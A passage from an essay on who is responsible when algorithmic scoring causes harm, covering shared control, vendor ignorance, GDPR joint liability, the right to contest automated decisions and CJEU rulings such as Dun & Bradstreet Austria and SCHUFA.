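The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. When a decision uses an algorithm, vendors, data scientists and software also contribute to it. Someone could then argue that control is shared among so many that nobody had enough of it to be responsible.

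Dividing control among several people can give more people the power to prevent a harm. Suppose one manager decides to keep old reports on file, another lowers the cut-off, and a third halves the time for each review. A family then suffers a needless investigation that would not have happened without all three changes. Although no manager caused the investigation alone, each could have prevented it by not making their change.

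Responsibility is harder to assign if any two of the three changes would have been enough to cause the investigation, because no manager could then have prevented it alone. The managers could have prevented it together, however, and the head of the agency could have told one of them to check the combined effect. The head may therefore be partly responsible for not giving anyone that task.

Ignorance excuses someone more than shared control does, but only if the ignorance was reasonable. A new caseworker can't be expected to discover how the software weighs old reports. A vendor that never tested its model for discrimination has chosen not to know, and so has a deployer that bought the model without asking for test results.

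Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them. She might collect €10,000 from a credit agency, which could then try to recover €6,000 from a bank that was also responsible, without involving her. This doesn't cover every vendor. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a company that only supplies software usually has no influence over how the deployer processes particular people's data.

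### What the right to contest adds

The affected person often knows something that neither the software nor the reviewer does. A mother may know that the neighbour who made three reports has a grudge, or an applicant may know that a debt on his file belongs to his brother. A right to contest the decision lets people bring in that knowledge, so it can give them some control over their own cases.

A person who wants to contest an automated decision first needs to know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data. The agency could not meet this duty by giving her a complicated formula, but it might do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it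 claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her right to an explanation. Such an explanation would have helped OQ far more than SCHUFA's broad outline.

Green objects that the right to human intervention burdens people who have already been harmed and may lack the time or knowledge to use it. The second reviewer may be no better than the first at judging the software. An agency can reduce that problem by giving the appeal to someone who examines the evidence without seeing the score. British police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The suspect then gets a second review but cannot tell the reviewer about information she lacks.

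Nominal oversight can also remove the right to contest a decision, because Article 22 and its British replacement give that right only to people facing solely automated decisions. If a deployer persuades a court that its hurried reviewer was meaningfully involved, the person may have fewer rights than if there had been no reviewer. Other laws may still provide an appeal, but the US privacy group EPIC has criticised the ICO's guidance for its narrow scope. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by letting people contest any significant decision that uses a score, even if a person signs it off.

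Even a good appeal process may correct few mistakes directly. Suppose 50 decisions are wrong, five of the people affected contest theirs, and the second reviewer corrects four, leaving 46 wrong. If those four cases reveal a faulty rule that caused 30 of the errors, the deployer can fix all 30 by changing the rule and reopening the files. But the four safeguards in Britain's act do not include a duty to look for other people affected by the same problem.

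OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. By then, SCHUFA said, it had erased the score she was challenging. The ruling changed the legal position of credit agencies across the EU but did little for her loan application.
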